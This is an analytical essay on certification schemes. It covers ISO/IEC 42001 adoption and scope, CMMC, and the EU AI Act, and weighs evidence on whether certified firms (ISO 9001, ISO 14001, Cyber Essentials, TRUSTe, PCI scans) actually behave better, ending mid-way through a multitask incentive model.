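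A defence of this kind is probably worth less to most companies than a certificate that wins contracts. Suppose the job-screening firm has a 2 per cent chance each year of a lawsuit that would cost it $1 million, and following the NIST framework would let it defeat half of such lawsuits. The defence is then worth $10,000 a year. To use it, the firm would have to prove in court that it had followed the framework. That check would come only after something had gone wrong, and the firm's best evidence might well be a report from an outside auditor.

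### Did certifiability cause adoption?

The Cybersecurity Framework shows that guidance can spread without a certificate, though surveys measure "adoption" loosely. The defence case suggests that certifiability matters more for compliance than for adoption. Contractors faced the same 110 requirements before and after the Pentagon announced outside assessments. While nobody checked, compliance was poor even though it was compulsory. As the assessments approached, self-scores rose and companies signed up for certification faster than the Pentagon had expected.

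But the Pentagon also planned to refuse contracts to companies that failed, so contractors faced a new check and a new penalty at the same time. The penalty can't work without some kind of check, and providing one may be the main contribution of certifiability. Government inspectors could do the checking instead of a private certification body, if there were enough of them. The Pentagon is also an unusually powerful buyer, and many of its suppliers have no comparable customer. A company that buys a job-screening tool can't expect the seller to spend $100,000 on an assessment to please it.

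Contractors' scores might have improved even without CMMC, because over the same period attacks on them were getting worse and more specialist firms were offering small suppliers ready-made security. The evidence from BS 7799 has the same weakness, since the standard's auditable part appeared just as businesses were going online. Neither case has a comparison group of similar companies with the same guidance and customers but no prospect of an audit.

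The suspension of CMMC offers a rough test in the other direction. If contractors keep paying for outside assessments that the Pentagon no longer requires, the certificate must have some other value to them, perhaps in selling to large contractors. If new certificates fall well below the 279 of June 2026, the Pentagon's mandate was probably the main reason contractors got certified. Even that result would need careful interpretation, because contractors that expect the requirement to return may get certified early or wait to see what the new version requires.

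## Who has been certified to ISO/IEC 42001, and what the certificate covers

No buyer like the Pentagon requires ISO/IEC 42001. Companies have been free to ignore it since it was published in December 2023, and nearly all have. But some large customers now ask about it, and several well-known AI companies hold a certificate. The certificate's value to a customer depends on what the standard requires and which part of the company the auditor examined.

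### What the standard demands

The standard's compulsory clauses are 4 to 10. A firm first identifies who has a stake in its AI systems, which laws and contracts apply, and what its AI management system will cover (clause 4). Its top managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities (clause 5), and the firm assesses its risks and sets objectives (clause 6). It must provide skilled staff, resources and documents (clause 7), carry out what it planned (clause 8), monitor and audit the results (clause 9) and correct what went wrong (clause 10).

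The firm also has to decide what role it plays. Manimbo and Sigman (2026) explain in *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs* that an organisation may be a user, a provider or a developer of AI, and that its share of the work depends on its role. Both work for Schellman, a certification body that sells these audits. If the job-screening firm builds its product on another company's language model, it shares some duties with that company and has to settle who does what.

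Clause 6 includes an AI system impact assessment, which has no counterpart in ISO/IEC 27001. The firm uses it to work out what its system could do to individuals, groups and society. In a separate risk assessment, the firm judges how likely and serious each problem is and decides how to deal with it. Manimbo and Sigman advise firms to assess impacts first, because the results show which risks to look at. The firm then records the risks in a register, which the auditor will want to see.

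Suppose the screening tool handles 40,000 applications a month from qualified people and wrongly rejects 1 per cent of them. The firm's customers may never complain, since they still get plenty of good candidates, so the commercial risk looks small. But 400 people a month lose a chance at a job, and if most of them have career gaps caused by illness, the harm falls mainly on one group. A firm that assessed only its own business risks could easily miss this. ISO/IEC 42005, a guidance document, covers impact assessments in more detail.

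The 38 controls in Annex A fall into nine groups.

| Group | Controls | Example of what a firm does |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | Writes an AI policy and reviews it |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Gives staff a way to report concerns |
| Resources | 5 | Records the data, tools, computers and people each system needs |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Documents possible effects on individuals and society |
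| System life cycle | 9 | Specifies, tests, releases and monitors each system |
| Data | 5 | Records where data came from and checks its quality |
| Information for others | 4 | Tells users how a system works and reports incidents |
| Use of AI | 3 | Keeps each system to its intended use |
| Suppliers and customers | 3 | Settles who is responsible for what |

Most of these controls require a firm to have a process or a record, and very few are technical safeguards. AI Era's *ISO/IEC 42001* notes that the standard leaves technical security to ISO/IEC 27001. A developer that wants to show customers how it protects its models from theft therefore needs a second certificate or other evidence.

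### One control in an audit

One of the life-cycle controls requires a firm to define and document how it tests an AI system, and to set criteria for using those tests. An auditor would probably ask for the test plan first and check that the firm wrote it before running the tests. The auditor might then pick five releases from the past year and, for each one, ask for the test results, the data used and the name of the person who approved it.

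Suppose the plan requires each new version of the screening tool to agree with experienced recruiters on at least 85 per cent of 2,000 test applications. Four of the five releases scored between 86 and 90 per cent. The other scored 82 per cent, and the firm released it anyway. The auditor has found a non-conformity if nobody recorded a reason, but may have nothing to report if the plan lets a senior manager approve exceptions and one approved this release in writing.

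The firm chose the 85 per cent itself. A good auditor might ask how it arrived at that figure and whether it fits the risks in the firm's register, but the standard contains no figure to compare it with. If the firm had written 80 per cent into its plan, all five releases would have passed without an exception. The control is still useful because a firm that has to write down a threshold in advance can't quietly lower it after a bad result, but it gives the buyer no assurance that the threshold was high enough.

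### How many organisations hold a certificate

The latest edition of the annual ISO Survey is the first to include an official count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, according to Global ACI's October 2026 announcement, *ISO Survey 2025*. The count covers certificates that were valid on 31 December 2025.

The numbers in companies' marketing are older and much rougher. ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, put the total at fewer than 500 organisations in early 2026. Explore Agentic's glossary dates the first hundred to about the same time. In October the Malaysian technology company Aventra Group described itself as one of fewer than 400 holders worldwide, in a press release carried by LiveNews.co.nz (*Among the Giants*, 2026). These figures are consistent with a total of 350 to 400 in the second half of 2026, but they are weak evidence for it, because "fewer than 400" is only an upper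 limit and a newly certified company has an incentive to make its certificate sound rare.

The true total could well be higher. A count based on press releases will miss companies that didn't issue one, and probably many in China, which held about a third of all ISO/IEC 27001 certificates in 2024. The official survey also leaves out unaccredited certificates and everything issued in 2026, and it may miss some German certificates.

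Early claims of certification also need care. Sigman (2025) recalls in *ISO 42001* that, before ISO and IEC had published the final text, one organisation announced it was the first to be certified. The announcement confused buyers about the difference between accredited and unaccredited certificates.

ISO/IEC 27001 gained certificates much faster at first than ISO/IEC 42001 has, if the trade's figures for the newer standard are roughly right. ISO's surveys recorded 5,797 ISO/IEC 27001 certificates at the end of 2006, a little over a year after publication, and 7,732 a year later. But many of those companies only had to switch from its British predecessor, which had offered certification since 1999, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 had no predecessor to switch from.

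There were also few accredited auditors at first. The American accreditation body, ANAB, accredited Schellman first for the standard. It did not accredit DQS, a large German competitor, until February 2026 (DQS, 2026). The British Standards Institution (BSI) followed in March, and says this made it the first certification body with American, British and Dutch accreditation (BSI, 2026). A month later, BSI still described the number of certified organisations as small. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the slow start was due to weak demand and how much to a shortage of accredited auditors.

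### Who the holders are

Relatively few certificate holders seem to build AI models. Manimbo and Sigman list frontier model developers and software companies among the adopters, along with law firms, advertising agencies and makers of medical devices. SGS's *Certifying the First Legislative Body Worldwide Against ISO/IEC 42001* (2026) reports that the lower house of Bahrain's parliament was certified. An organisation that uses AI qualifies even if somebody else developed it.

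Among frontier developers, Anthropic has held a certificate since January 2025, according to AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)*, an unofficial online guide. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, announced its certificate in November 2024. Patil reports in *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023* that auditors had no findings when they returned in November 2025. Oracle says it was among the first cloud providers to "pursue" the standard, which a company can do without being certified.

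The certificates vary widely in scope. The Microsoft entry below comes from AI Era and the IBM entry from Explore Agentic, both small reference sites. The other entries come from the companies themselves.

| Holder | Certified | What the certificate covers |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | November 2024 | Four services: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe |
| Microsoft | By early 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot, with more products planned |
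| IBM | By April 2026 | The Granite family of models |
| Auditdata | April 2026 | The company's own use of AI in developing software, consulting and internal work |

Bedrock gives AWS customers access to AI models, including some developed by other companies. The AWS certificate covers how AWS manages Bedrock, but it cannot cover how another company trained a model or tested it for dangerous capabilities, because that work happened outside AWS. Customers who want to know about that work also have to look at the model's developer.

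Auditdata, a Danish software company, holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that covers only its use of AI in supporting software development and product improvement, in consulting, and in internal processes (Auditdata, 2026). A hospital buying an Auditdata product with an AI feature would have to ask whether the certificate covers that feature. The certificate also refers to a particular version of the statement of applicability, so the hospital would need that document to find out which controls Auditdata left out.

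A company can expand the scope of a certificate it already holds. MarTech Series reports that Integral Ad Science, which checks online advertising for fraud and other problems, expanded its certificate to cover the AI in its Quality Attention and Ad Fraud products. Before the change, the company could truthfully have told customers who used only those two products that it was certified, even though the certificate did not yet cover the AI in them.

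In a large group, several legal entities may each need a certificate. KPMG (2025) announced one for KPMG International, the body that coordinates the accounting network, after member firms in Australia, Spain, India and the United States had obtained theirs. A client of a KPMG firm elsewhere can't assume that any of these five certificates covers the people doing its work.

Showing that a frontier developer has no certificate is harder, because a company may hold one without advertising it and the CertSearch database is incomplete. A customer who wants to know whether Google, OpenAI or any other developer is certified should ask for the certificate itself and check that its scope includes the model the customer plans to use. A developer without a certificate may still follow much of the standard, as some German firms do with ISO/IEC 27001.

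### Microsoft and its suppliers

The clearest demand for ISO/IEC 42001 comes from Microsoft, whose suppliers must confirm every year that they meet its data protection requirements. Schellman's *An Overview of Microsoft DPR, Its New AI Requirements* (2024) describes the AI rules Microsoft added in a draft of version 10, probably the largest update since 2018. In version 11, according to the compliance vendor Drata, the certificate was relevant to "sensitive use" of AI.

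Version 12 of Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (March 2026) goes further and requires independent assurance from every supplier that provides AI systems. This covers companies that develop the systems and those that install or run them for Microsoft. The supplier can either hire an assessor to check it against the AI section of Microsoft's requirements or submit an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

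Microsoft enforces this through its purchasing software, which checks whether a supplier's status is green or red before a new engagement can go ahead. A supplier that misses the 90-day deadline for its tasks turns red and can't receive new purchase orders for the work the programme covers. The programme's staff have no authority to extend the deadline for the yearly self-attestation.

Sigman wrote in 2025 that Microsoft's programme required suppliers with high-risk uses of AI to get certified. Under version 12, a supplier can instead submit a letter from an assessor. The assessor can be an accountant, a qualified ISO auditor or someone with a recognised privacy or security qualification, a much larger group than the accredited certification bodies. The letter can't contain any reservations, so the supplier must fix any faults first, and it must also pay for the assessment.

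The assessment may well be cheaper for a supplier whose other customers never ask about AI. The certificate makes more sense for a company with several customers who do ask, because it can send them all the same document. If even a few thousand companies supply AI systems to Microsoft, a worldwide total of a few hundred certificates would mean that most of them chose the assessment. Microsoft's rule is therefore strong evidence that large buyers want an outside check on AI suppliers, but weaker evidence that they need an ISO certificate.

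Microsoft is careful about certificate scope in at least one part of the programme. Companies that provide online software may have to submit an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for the service named in the contract, and the guide includes the instruction "Please do not submit a datacenter certification." The entry for AI systems lists only ISO/IEC 42001, without specifying what the certificate must cover. If Microsoft's reviewers did not check the scope, a supplier could satisfy the rule with a certificate for its internal use of AI while selling Microsoft something else.

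### Other reasons to get certified

A company that already holds ISO/IEC 27001 can reuse much of the work it did for that certificate when it seeks ISO/IEC 42001, and according to Manimbo and Sigman an auditor can cover security and AI in the same interviews. Dynascale, a technology group on the Isle of Man, obtained both certificates through one combined audit (iomtoday.co.im, *Isle of Man firm secures ISO certification for AI governance*, 2026). If 1 per cent of the 96,709 ISO/IEC 27001 certificates from 2024 led to an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, there would be almost 1,000 more ISO/IEC 42001 certificates.

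Some certified companies hope the certificate will shorten customers' checks. Aventra promises in a press release that clients can "entirely bypass" supplier reviews that take months. Aventra can't promise this, because the customer decides which checks to make. A bank that buys a tool for lending decisions would be unwise to skip its own review because the supplier is certified. Sigman makes the more modest point that some companies want a standard way to answer customers' questions about AI risk.

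Public and private tenders may add to the demand, but there is little evidence of how many require the certificate, apart from what vendors and certification bodies say. Researchers could collect several thousand tenders for AI products and count how many required ISO/IEC 42001, how many gave extra points for it, and how many accepted an equivalent.

Companies have also hoped that the certificate would protect them legally. In February 2026, Manimbo and Sigman were still citing the defence in Colorado's AI law, but Dhiman notes that Colorado repealed and replaced that law the same year. A company that had paid for an audit mainly to get the defence would have been left with a certificate after the law offering the defence was gone.

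### Where the certificate stands under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include many hiring tools, so the job-screening firm would probably have to meet those duties if it sold its product in Europe. It would need to manage the tool's risks, control the quality of its data, keep logs, let people oversee the tool, and make it accurate and secure enough for its purpose.

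The Act states these duties in general terms, and a harmonised standard can fill in the detail. The European Commission asks the European standards organisations to write a standard for part of the law. They publish it, and if the Commission is satisfied, it lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a listed standard gets a presumption of conformity, which holds unless authorities find evidence that the company doesn't comply. A company may comply in another way, but then it has to show that its method is good enough.

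ISO/IEC 42001 does not give this presumption of conformity, even though it was adopted as a European standard in 2026, because the Commission has not listed it under the AI Act. ISMS.online calls it the "leading candidate" for that role, but the European organisations wrote a separate quality-management standard for the purpose, EN 18286, dated July 2026. According to CEPA, the Commission has yet to formally recognise EN 18286.

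Dhiman points out that the Act decides in advance which uses are high-risk, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 lets each organisation assess its own risks. The job-screening firm could rate its tool as low-risk, follow its procedures and pass an ISO audit, yet still break European law. A competent auditor should notice that the firm had overlooked a law that applies to it, but the auditor's job isn't to decide whether the tool complies with that law.

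A certified firm can use the same inventory of AI systems, test records and incident procedure for both the certificate and the Act, so it should find it easier to collect what the Act requires. For most hiring tools, the Act lets the provider check its own conformity without an outside body. In those cases a certificate could give customers some independent evidence, though the Act doesn't require one.

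The firm also has more time than it expected. Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 the EU's institutions agreed to postpone them, as Dhiman recounts. The rules for stand-alone systems such as hiring tools now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI used as a safety component in products such as machinery apply from 2 August 2028. The delay weakens one of the main arguments for getting certified early. A firm that was certified in December 2024 to prepare for August 2026 will have to renew its three-year certificate at about the time the rules for hiring tools take effect.

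Frontier developers have had separate duties for their general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and ISO/IEC 42001 does not give a presumption of conformity with those either.

### What the auditor has confirmed

An accredited certificate means that an independent body examined a sample of evidence and found that the organisation ran an AI management system within a stated scope. This is useful because a supplier that can't say who is responsible for its model, or what it would do if the model failed, is risky however impressive its product looks.

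The certificate covers a company's management system and does not mean that any particular model is safe, lawful or fair. Auditdata's published certificate includes the sentence "This certificate does not authorize the labeling of products, processes and services." The company may tell customers that its management system is certified, but it can't put a mark on its software as if an auditor had approved the product.

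The screening tool accepted applicants from one group at 61 per cent of the rate for another. Suppose, for example, that the firm measured this gap, attributed it to differences in qualifications, recorded its reasons and told its customers. An ISO auditor could find that the firm had followed its procedures and recommend a certificate. A court might later decide that the tool discriminated unlawfully. Both could be right, because the auditor examined how the firm dealt with the gap and the court examined what the tool did to applicants.

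## Whether certified firms behave better

Buyers who require a certificate usually hope for better conduct, such as fewer faulty parts, data leaks or injuries. Certified firms often look better on such measures, but the certificate may not be the reason.

Certified firms may behave better simply because careful firms are more likely to apply, which researchers call selection. Certification may also improve a firm by making it fix its faults to pass, which they call a treatment effect. Or a firm may hold the certificate without following the standard in its daily work, so that its records look better than its conduct. This is known as decoupling.

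Suppose certified factories report three injuries a year per 100 workers and other factories report five. Each explanation implies a different history.

| Explanation | Before certification | After certification | What a surprise visit would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 3 at the factories that later certify, 5 at the others | 3 and 5 | Good practice that is older than the certificate |
| Treatment | 5 at both | 3 and 5 | New practices in daily use |
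| Decoupling | 5 at both | 5 at both, but certified factories record only 3 | Written procedures that staff ignore |

Researchers who have data from before and after certification can compare changes instead of levels:

effect = change at certified firms − change at similar uncertified firms.

If injuries per 100 workers fell from five to three at certified factories and from five to four at the others, the estimated effect of certification would be one fewer injury per 100 workers. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without certification, which would be false if the certified factories were also replacing dangerous machines.

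Researchers could deal with this problem by offering to pay for certification at a randomly chosen half of several hundred firms, then comparing all the firms that got the offer with all those that didn't. To detect decoupling, they would also need measurements that firms couldn't prepare for, like the repeat readings in the Gujarat trial.

### ISO 9001 employers in California

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching firms that adopted ISO 9001 with similar firms that did not. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business afterwards. Among the surviving firms, adopters' sales, jobs, total payroll and average annual earnings grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

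Matching controls for differences that researchers can see, such as size and industry, but not for what only managers know. A company that expects to close next year is unlikely to pay for a three-year certificate, so adopters might survive more often even if ISO 9001 did nothing for them. The growth in sales is also weak evidence of better conduct, because customers may reward the certificate itself, as Terlaak and King's results suggest.

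Injuries are more informative because customers rarely see them and so can't easily reward a firm for having fewer. The small fall in injuries suggests that something changed inside the firms, even though ISO 9001 isn't a safety standard. But if the injury rate fell while the total cost of injuries didn't, the firms may have avoided mostly minor injuries.

### Insurance claims under Cyber Essentials

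The British government's Cyber Essentials scheme requires five basic defences: firewalls, secure settings, limits on who has access, malware protection, and prompt security updates. A firm gets the ordinary certificate by completing a self-assessment that an outside body reviews. Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent tests of the firm's systems.

Pye Tait Consulting's government-commissioned *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) cites an official finding, based on 2022 data, that certified organisations made 80 per cent fewer cyber insurance claims than organisations with the same policy but no certificate. In her speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the cybersecurity minister, Feryal Clark, put the figure at 92 per cent and said the government could now prove that the scheme improves security.

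Selection alone could produce a gap this large. Suppose that certification prevents no attacks, and that each year 1 per cent of careful firms and 6 per cent of careless firms make a claim. If every certified firm is careful but only a fifth of uncertified firms are, the claim rate will be 1 per cent for certified firms and 5 per cent for uncertified ones, a difference of 80 per cent.

Certified firms are unusual enough to make this a concern. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 organisations held a certificate in February 2024, fewer than 1 per cent of those eligible. The insurance may also add bias, because firms with an annual turnover under £20 million can get a policy free with the certificate. If the certified firms in the comparison got their insurance free while the others bought it, the others may have bought it because they expected trouble.

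Pye Tait Consulting asked current and former Cyber Essentials certificate holders how fully they would have put each of the scheme's five defences in place without it. The average answers ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. These scores suggest that certification changed very little, but they may understate its effect because people tend to overrate what they would have done anyway. Some holders also described real changes. One large employer said that without the scheme, nobody would have kept track of 500 to 600 machines that were near the end of their useful life.

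In the same survey, 35 per cent of holders said they first got certified mainly because government contracts required it. These firms didn't get certified mainly out of concern for security, so selection is a weaker explanation for any advantage they have. A better test would be for insurers to compare them with similar uncertified firms. If the certified firms still made far fewer claims, the case that certification itself reduces claims would be much stronger.

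A requirement that covers a whole group of firms also reduces selection bias, because careful firms are not the only ones asked to certify. *Cyber Essentials FAQs*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reports that a large wealth management company asked all of its independent partner firms, more than 2,800 of them, to get Cyber Essentials Plus, and security incidents fell by around 80 per cent. But the figure has no comparison group, and the company may have introduced other defences at the same time. The NCSC also promotes the scheme, so it has a reason to choose a flattering example.

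The evidence that the five defences work is stronger than the evidence that certification works. Pye Tait Consulting cites a 2015 study by Such and colleagues, in which the defences dealt with 99 per cent of 200 weaknesses that an attacker could exploit over the internet. In a later study of 20 small and medium-sized firms, the defences dealt fully with 69 per cent of 137 weaknesses and partly with another 29 per cent. A firm could get the same protection without being certified, and could lose it after certification if it stopped installing updates.

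### Why breaches are hard to compare

Customers who ask for ISO/IEC 27001 or SOC 2 want to know whether holders suffer fewer breaches, but a convincing answer would take a lot of data. If 2 per cent of uncertified firms had a serious breach each year and certification cut that to 1 per cent, researchers would need about 2,300 firms in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting even this large an effect in one year's data.

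Pye Tait Consulting's evaluation of Cyber Essentials used measures other than breaches, because successful attacks may be rare and organisations may not want to disclose them. Of 315 certificate holders that answered a question about supply-chain incidents, 8 per cent had noticed a reduction since they began using Cyber Essentials to manage that risk, 35 per cent had not, and 57 per cent couldn't say.

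Better security can increase the number of recorded breaches because firms detect more of them. If a group of certified firms has 10 breaches and detects 8, while a similar uncertified group has 14 and detects 5, the certified group will look worse in the records despite having fewer breaches. Certified firms may also hold more valuable data, which attracts more attacks.

The scope of a certificate also complicates research. If attackers get in through a product the certificate doesn't cover, a researcher has to decide whether to count this as a failure of certification. With SOC 2, the researcher can't compile a complete list of holders because there is no register.

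Security practices are easier to check than breaches. In the comparison survey by Pye Tait Consulting, 42 per cent of 53 organisations with ISO/IEC 27001 but not Cyber Essentials said they met only some of the five basic defences. With so few respondents, the true share could plausibly be between about 29 and 55 per cent. These organisations may still have complied with ISO/IEC 27001, which lets a firm choose its safeguards according to its own risks. But a customer might be surprised that a supplier with the more demanding certificate had not fully covered the basics.

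### Pollution at ISO 14001 plants

Pollution happens every day, so researchers can study it more easily than security breaches. Aravind and Christmann (2011) grouped ISO 14001-certified facilities by how well they had implemented the standard. According to Ferron Vilchez's (2016) summary of the study, firms that had put little time or money into maintaining and updating their systems did not perform significantly better than uncertified firms, but those that had implemented the standard well performed better. When all the certified facilities were combined, the difference from uncertified ones was not significant.

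An average can hide a real effect when only some firms improve. If 40 per cent of certified plants cut their pollution by 10 per cent and the rest changed nothing, the average cut would be only 4 per cent, which a small study might miss. *The impact of ISO 14001 on corporate environmental performance* uses 12 years of data to compare 66 Swedish manufacturers that had an environmental management system based on the standard with 50 that did not. It accounts for improvements firms made before adopting the system, which deals with one form of selection. It reports no statistically significant differences between certified and uncertified firms. This is evidence against a large average effect, but the study could have missed a modest one.

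In *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms’ Environmental Performance*, Nemati, Zheng and Hu (2016) studied how certification affected American makers of transport equipment at different levels of pollution. To deal with selection, they used an instrumental variable, a factor that influences whether a plant gets certified but should not otherwise affect its pollution. They found that certification significantly reduced toxic releases among the most polluting 10 per cent. The worst polluters also accounted for most of the reduction in Gujarat. Certification may do the most good at heavily polluting plants, which a cautious buyer would avoid, because they have more waste to cut.

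Some of the benefit of certification may come from managing environmental effects rather than from the audit. *The Promise of Different Types of Environmental Management Systems for Voluntary Governance* (2009) compares facilities with certified systems, complete but uncertified systems, and self-declared systems. After a correction for selection, all three types were associated with lower resource use. But the data come from a survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in which managers described their own facilities, and a manager who has just set up a system may be inclined to see improvements.

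Ferron Vilchez looked for decoupling in the same OECD survey, using answers from 1,961 factories in seven countries. She classed a factory as "symbolic" if its manager considered corporate image a very important reason for environmental practices but reported improvement in no more than two of five areas, such as waste and air pollution. Her statistical model, which adjusts for other factors, links symbolic behaviour to a higher chance of certification. In the raw data, however, 154 of the 645 certified factories (24 per cent) were symbolic, compared with 29 per cent of the rest. Adjusting for other factors can reverse a raw comparison, but a result that depends on the adjustments is weak evidence that certified factories are more often symbolic.

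### When untrustworthy websites want the seal most

A certificate can mislead buyers if the worst firms are especially keen to get it, a problem economists call adverse selection. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested for this among websites with a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified privacy practices. The paper measured sites' behavior using data from SiteAdvisor, which tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor gave each site a fresh email address and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned them for spyware.

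Edelman found that 50 of 924 sites with the TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, or 5.4 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent of more than half a million sites without it. A seal is good news about a site only if

chance that a trustworthy site has it > chance that an untrustworthy site has it.

In these data, about 1.7 in every 1,000 trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with about 3.8 in every 1,000 untrustworthy ones. So a visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it less after seeing the seal. The gap narrowed but remained significant when Edelman looked only at sites that offered downloads or had sign-up forms. *Adverse Selection in Online 'Trust' Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011) reports the same main finding.

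The seal's holders seem to have become less trustworthy over time. None of the 28 holders in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4 per cent of the 1,554 holders in January 2006. The early figures are uncertain because Edelman judged the earlier holders by how they behaved later. One explanation for the decline is that reputable companies gave the seal a good name, which then made it attractive to less trustworthy ones.

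TRUSTe objected that SiteAdvisor was a monitoring tool, not an authority on privacy, and that it sometimes wrongly rated sites untrustworthy. Edelman also disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. TRUSTe's rules did not limit how many emails a site could send, so a site could follow them and still fail SiteAdvisor's test. This is a fair defence against the charge that TRUSTe ignored its own rules, but it doesn't help visitors who took the seal as a sign of a decent business.

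Sites with a stricter seal from BBBOnLine, part of the Better Business Bureau, did better. Only three of the 287 were untrustworthy, or about 1 per cent. Applicants had to join a local branch of the bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. The evidence is thin, though, because there would be about a 7 per cent chance of seeing three or fewer untrustworthy sites even if the seal's holders were no better than other sites. The bureau had issued only 631 of these privacy seals, had a backlog of applicants and later closed the programme to new applicants.

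### Payment-card scans that missed the flaws

Shops that take card payments must meet the card industry's security standard. Most small online shops do this without an auditor, by filling in a questionnaire and passing a quarterly remote scan of their website. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, built a fake online shop with 35 deliberate flaws, 29 of which a scanner could in principle detect from outside. They ordered scans from six companies, fixed only what each scanner required, and recorded which flaws remained when the shop passed.

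All six scanners certified the shop while it still had serious flaws. The strictest left seven of the 29 flaws in place, and the most lenient left 25. Even the strictest missed two flaws that let an attacker send commands to the shop's database through a login form. A higher price did not guarantee a better scan, since one that cost $2,995 a year left 18 flaws and one that cost $250 left 15. All six also detected that the database was open to the internet, which should mean automatic failure, but only two required a fix.

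Two of the six companies were not on the industry's approved list, but one of them left only two more flaws than the weakest approved scanners did. The sample is too small to show whether approval makes a difference.

Rahaman and colleagues then tested 1,203 real websites that took card payments, using a gentler tool to avoid disrupting them. They found at least one disqualifying flaw on 86 per cent of the sites and two or more on 43 per cent. The most common flaw, on 63 per cent, was a missing check on scripts that the shop loads from other websites. An attacker would need some skill to exploit it, so the results don't mean that anyone could have robbed 86 per cent of the shops.

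The researchers assumed that most of the shops had passed a scan, because banks require it, but did not confirm this for each one. They also had no comparison group of shops outside the scheme, so the website tests can't show whether certified shops are safer than they would be without certification. The fake shop is better evidence because the researchers knew both its certificates and its flaws. It points to a different problem from ordinary decoupling, because a shop owner who passed one of these scans could honestly believe that the site was safe.

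### The charge that certificates are theatre

Critics of certification argue that firms appear to comply during the audit and then go back to working as before, and some evidence supports them. Ferron Vilchez describes Boiral's interviews with 189 managers and other employees, who complained of excessive bureaucracy under ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 and of audits that lacked rigour. If the accusations against Delve are true, some of its clients bought little more than the appearance of compliance.

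Certification can lead firms to find and fix real problems. The strictest card scanner made the researchers fix 21 flaws before their shop could pass, and the employer with hundreds of ageing machines found a real weakness. Facilities that implemented ISO 14001 well polluted less than uncertified ones, although good managers may partly explain the difference. The charge that certificates are only for show is therefore wrong about certification as a whole, but it fits some schemes and some certificate holders quite well. A buyer can't tell from the certificate alone whether it fits a particular supplier.

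### What makes a certificate change conduct

A firm that cares only about money will do the required work if

saving from skipping the work < chance of getting caught × loss if caught.

Suppose the job-screening firm could save $30,000 a year by skipping the tests that its own procedures require before each release, but would lose $200,000 if an auditor found out and its customers left. If the chance of getting caught is 10 per cent, the expected loss is $20,000, so the firm comes out ahead by skipping the tests. At 25 per cent, the expected loss rises to $50,000 and the firm is better off running them.

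Surprise visits can raise the chance of catching a firm that complies only around audit time. A firm that installs security updates only in the month before its yearly audit is up to date for only one month a year. An auditor who comes on the agreed date and checks only the current state of the computers will find nothing wrong, but one who comes on a random day will probably find updates missing. Automatic monitoring could check for missing updates all year. An announced audit can still work if the auditor reads logs from the previous months and the firm can't easily rewrite them.

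Frequent checks are not enough, however. The card industry's scans take place every quarter, but repeating a scan does not help if the scanner cannot detect the flaw. A shop that cannot prove compliance can lose its account with the bank. That penalty gives the shop no reason to fix a flaw that its scanner never reports, and some reason to avoid a stricter scanner.

A certifier also has to be willing to punish its customers. Websites with a TRUSTe seal had little reason to worry about losing it if they broke the rules. According to Edelman, TRUSTe had revoked only two seals in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none of them required a member to change its practices.

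Checks and penalties matter less when managers use the system to run the business. If the head of engineering at the job-screening firm looks at the test results every week to decide whether a release is ready, missing or false results will cause trouble long before the auditor arrives. But nobody else will notice that the file is out of date if it is only opened once a year by a compliance officer. This fits what Aravind and Christmann found, but managers who use such a system every day might well run a good firm without a certificate.

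## How rewarding certified tasks affects uncertified ones

Certification may also change work that the auditor never looks at. If the job-screening firm's engineers spend March preparing for an audit, they may put off interviewing rejected applicants to find out where the tool goes wrong. The audit may instead make those interviews easier, because the firm has put its records in order. A 1991 economic model helps explain when to expect each result.

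### The multitask argument

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) discuss a controversy over paying American teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill the basic skills being tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the critics could be right even if the tests measure basic skills perfectly, because rewarding one task also draws attention away from the others.

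Holmstrom and Milgrom use the same reasoning to explain why homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and a bonus would be easy to write into the contract. A builder in a hurry may take less care and give less advice, and the homeowner can't measure either. Contracts for commercial buildings often do include these bonuses. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that commercial buyers are better at specifying and checking quality, so a builder can't easily save time by doing worse work.

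All of this assumes that the tasks compete for the same person's time. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-level thinking, rewarding the first will encourage the second too.

### A small model of the firm

Suppose a firm chooses how much effort to put into certified work (a₁) and uncertified work (a₂). Each unit of effort is worth 1 to the firm, and the certificate adds a bonus of b for each unit of certified work. The firm's costs are

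½(a₁² + a₂²) + γa₁a₂.

The first term makes each extra unit of a task cost more than the last. The second depends on γ (gamma), which measures how doing more of one task changes the cost of the other. That cost rises if γ is positive, perhaps because the same people do both tasks, and falls if γ is negative, perhaps because both use the same records.

The firm adds effort to each task until the next unit would cost as much as it brings in:

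a₁ + γa₂ = 1 + b

a₂ + γa₁ = 1.

The second equation gives a₂ = 1 − γa₁. Putting this into the first and rearranging gives

a₁ = (1 + b − γ)/(1 − γ²)

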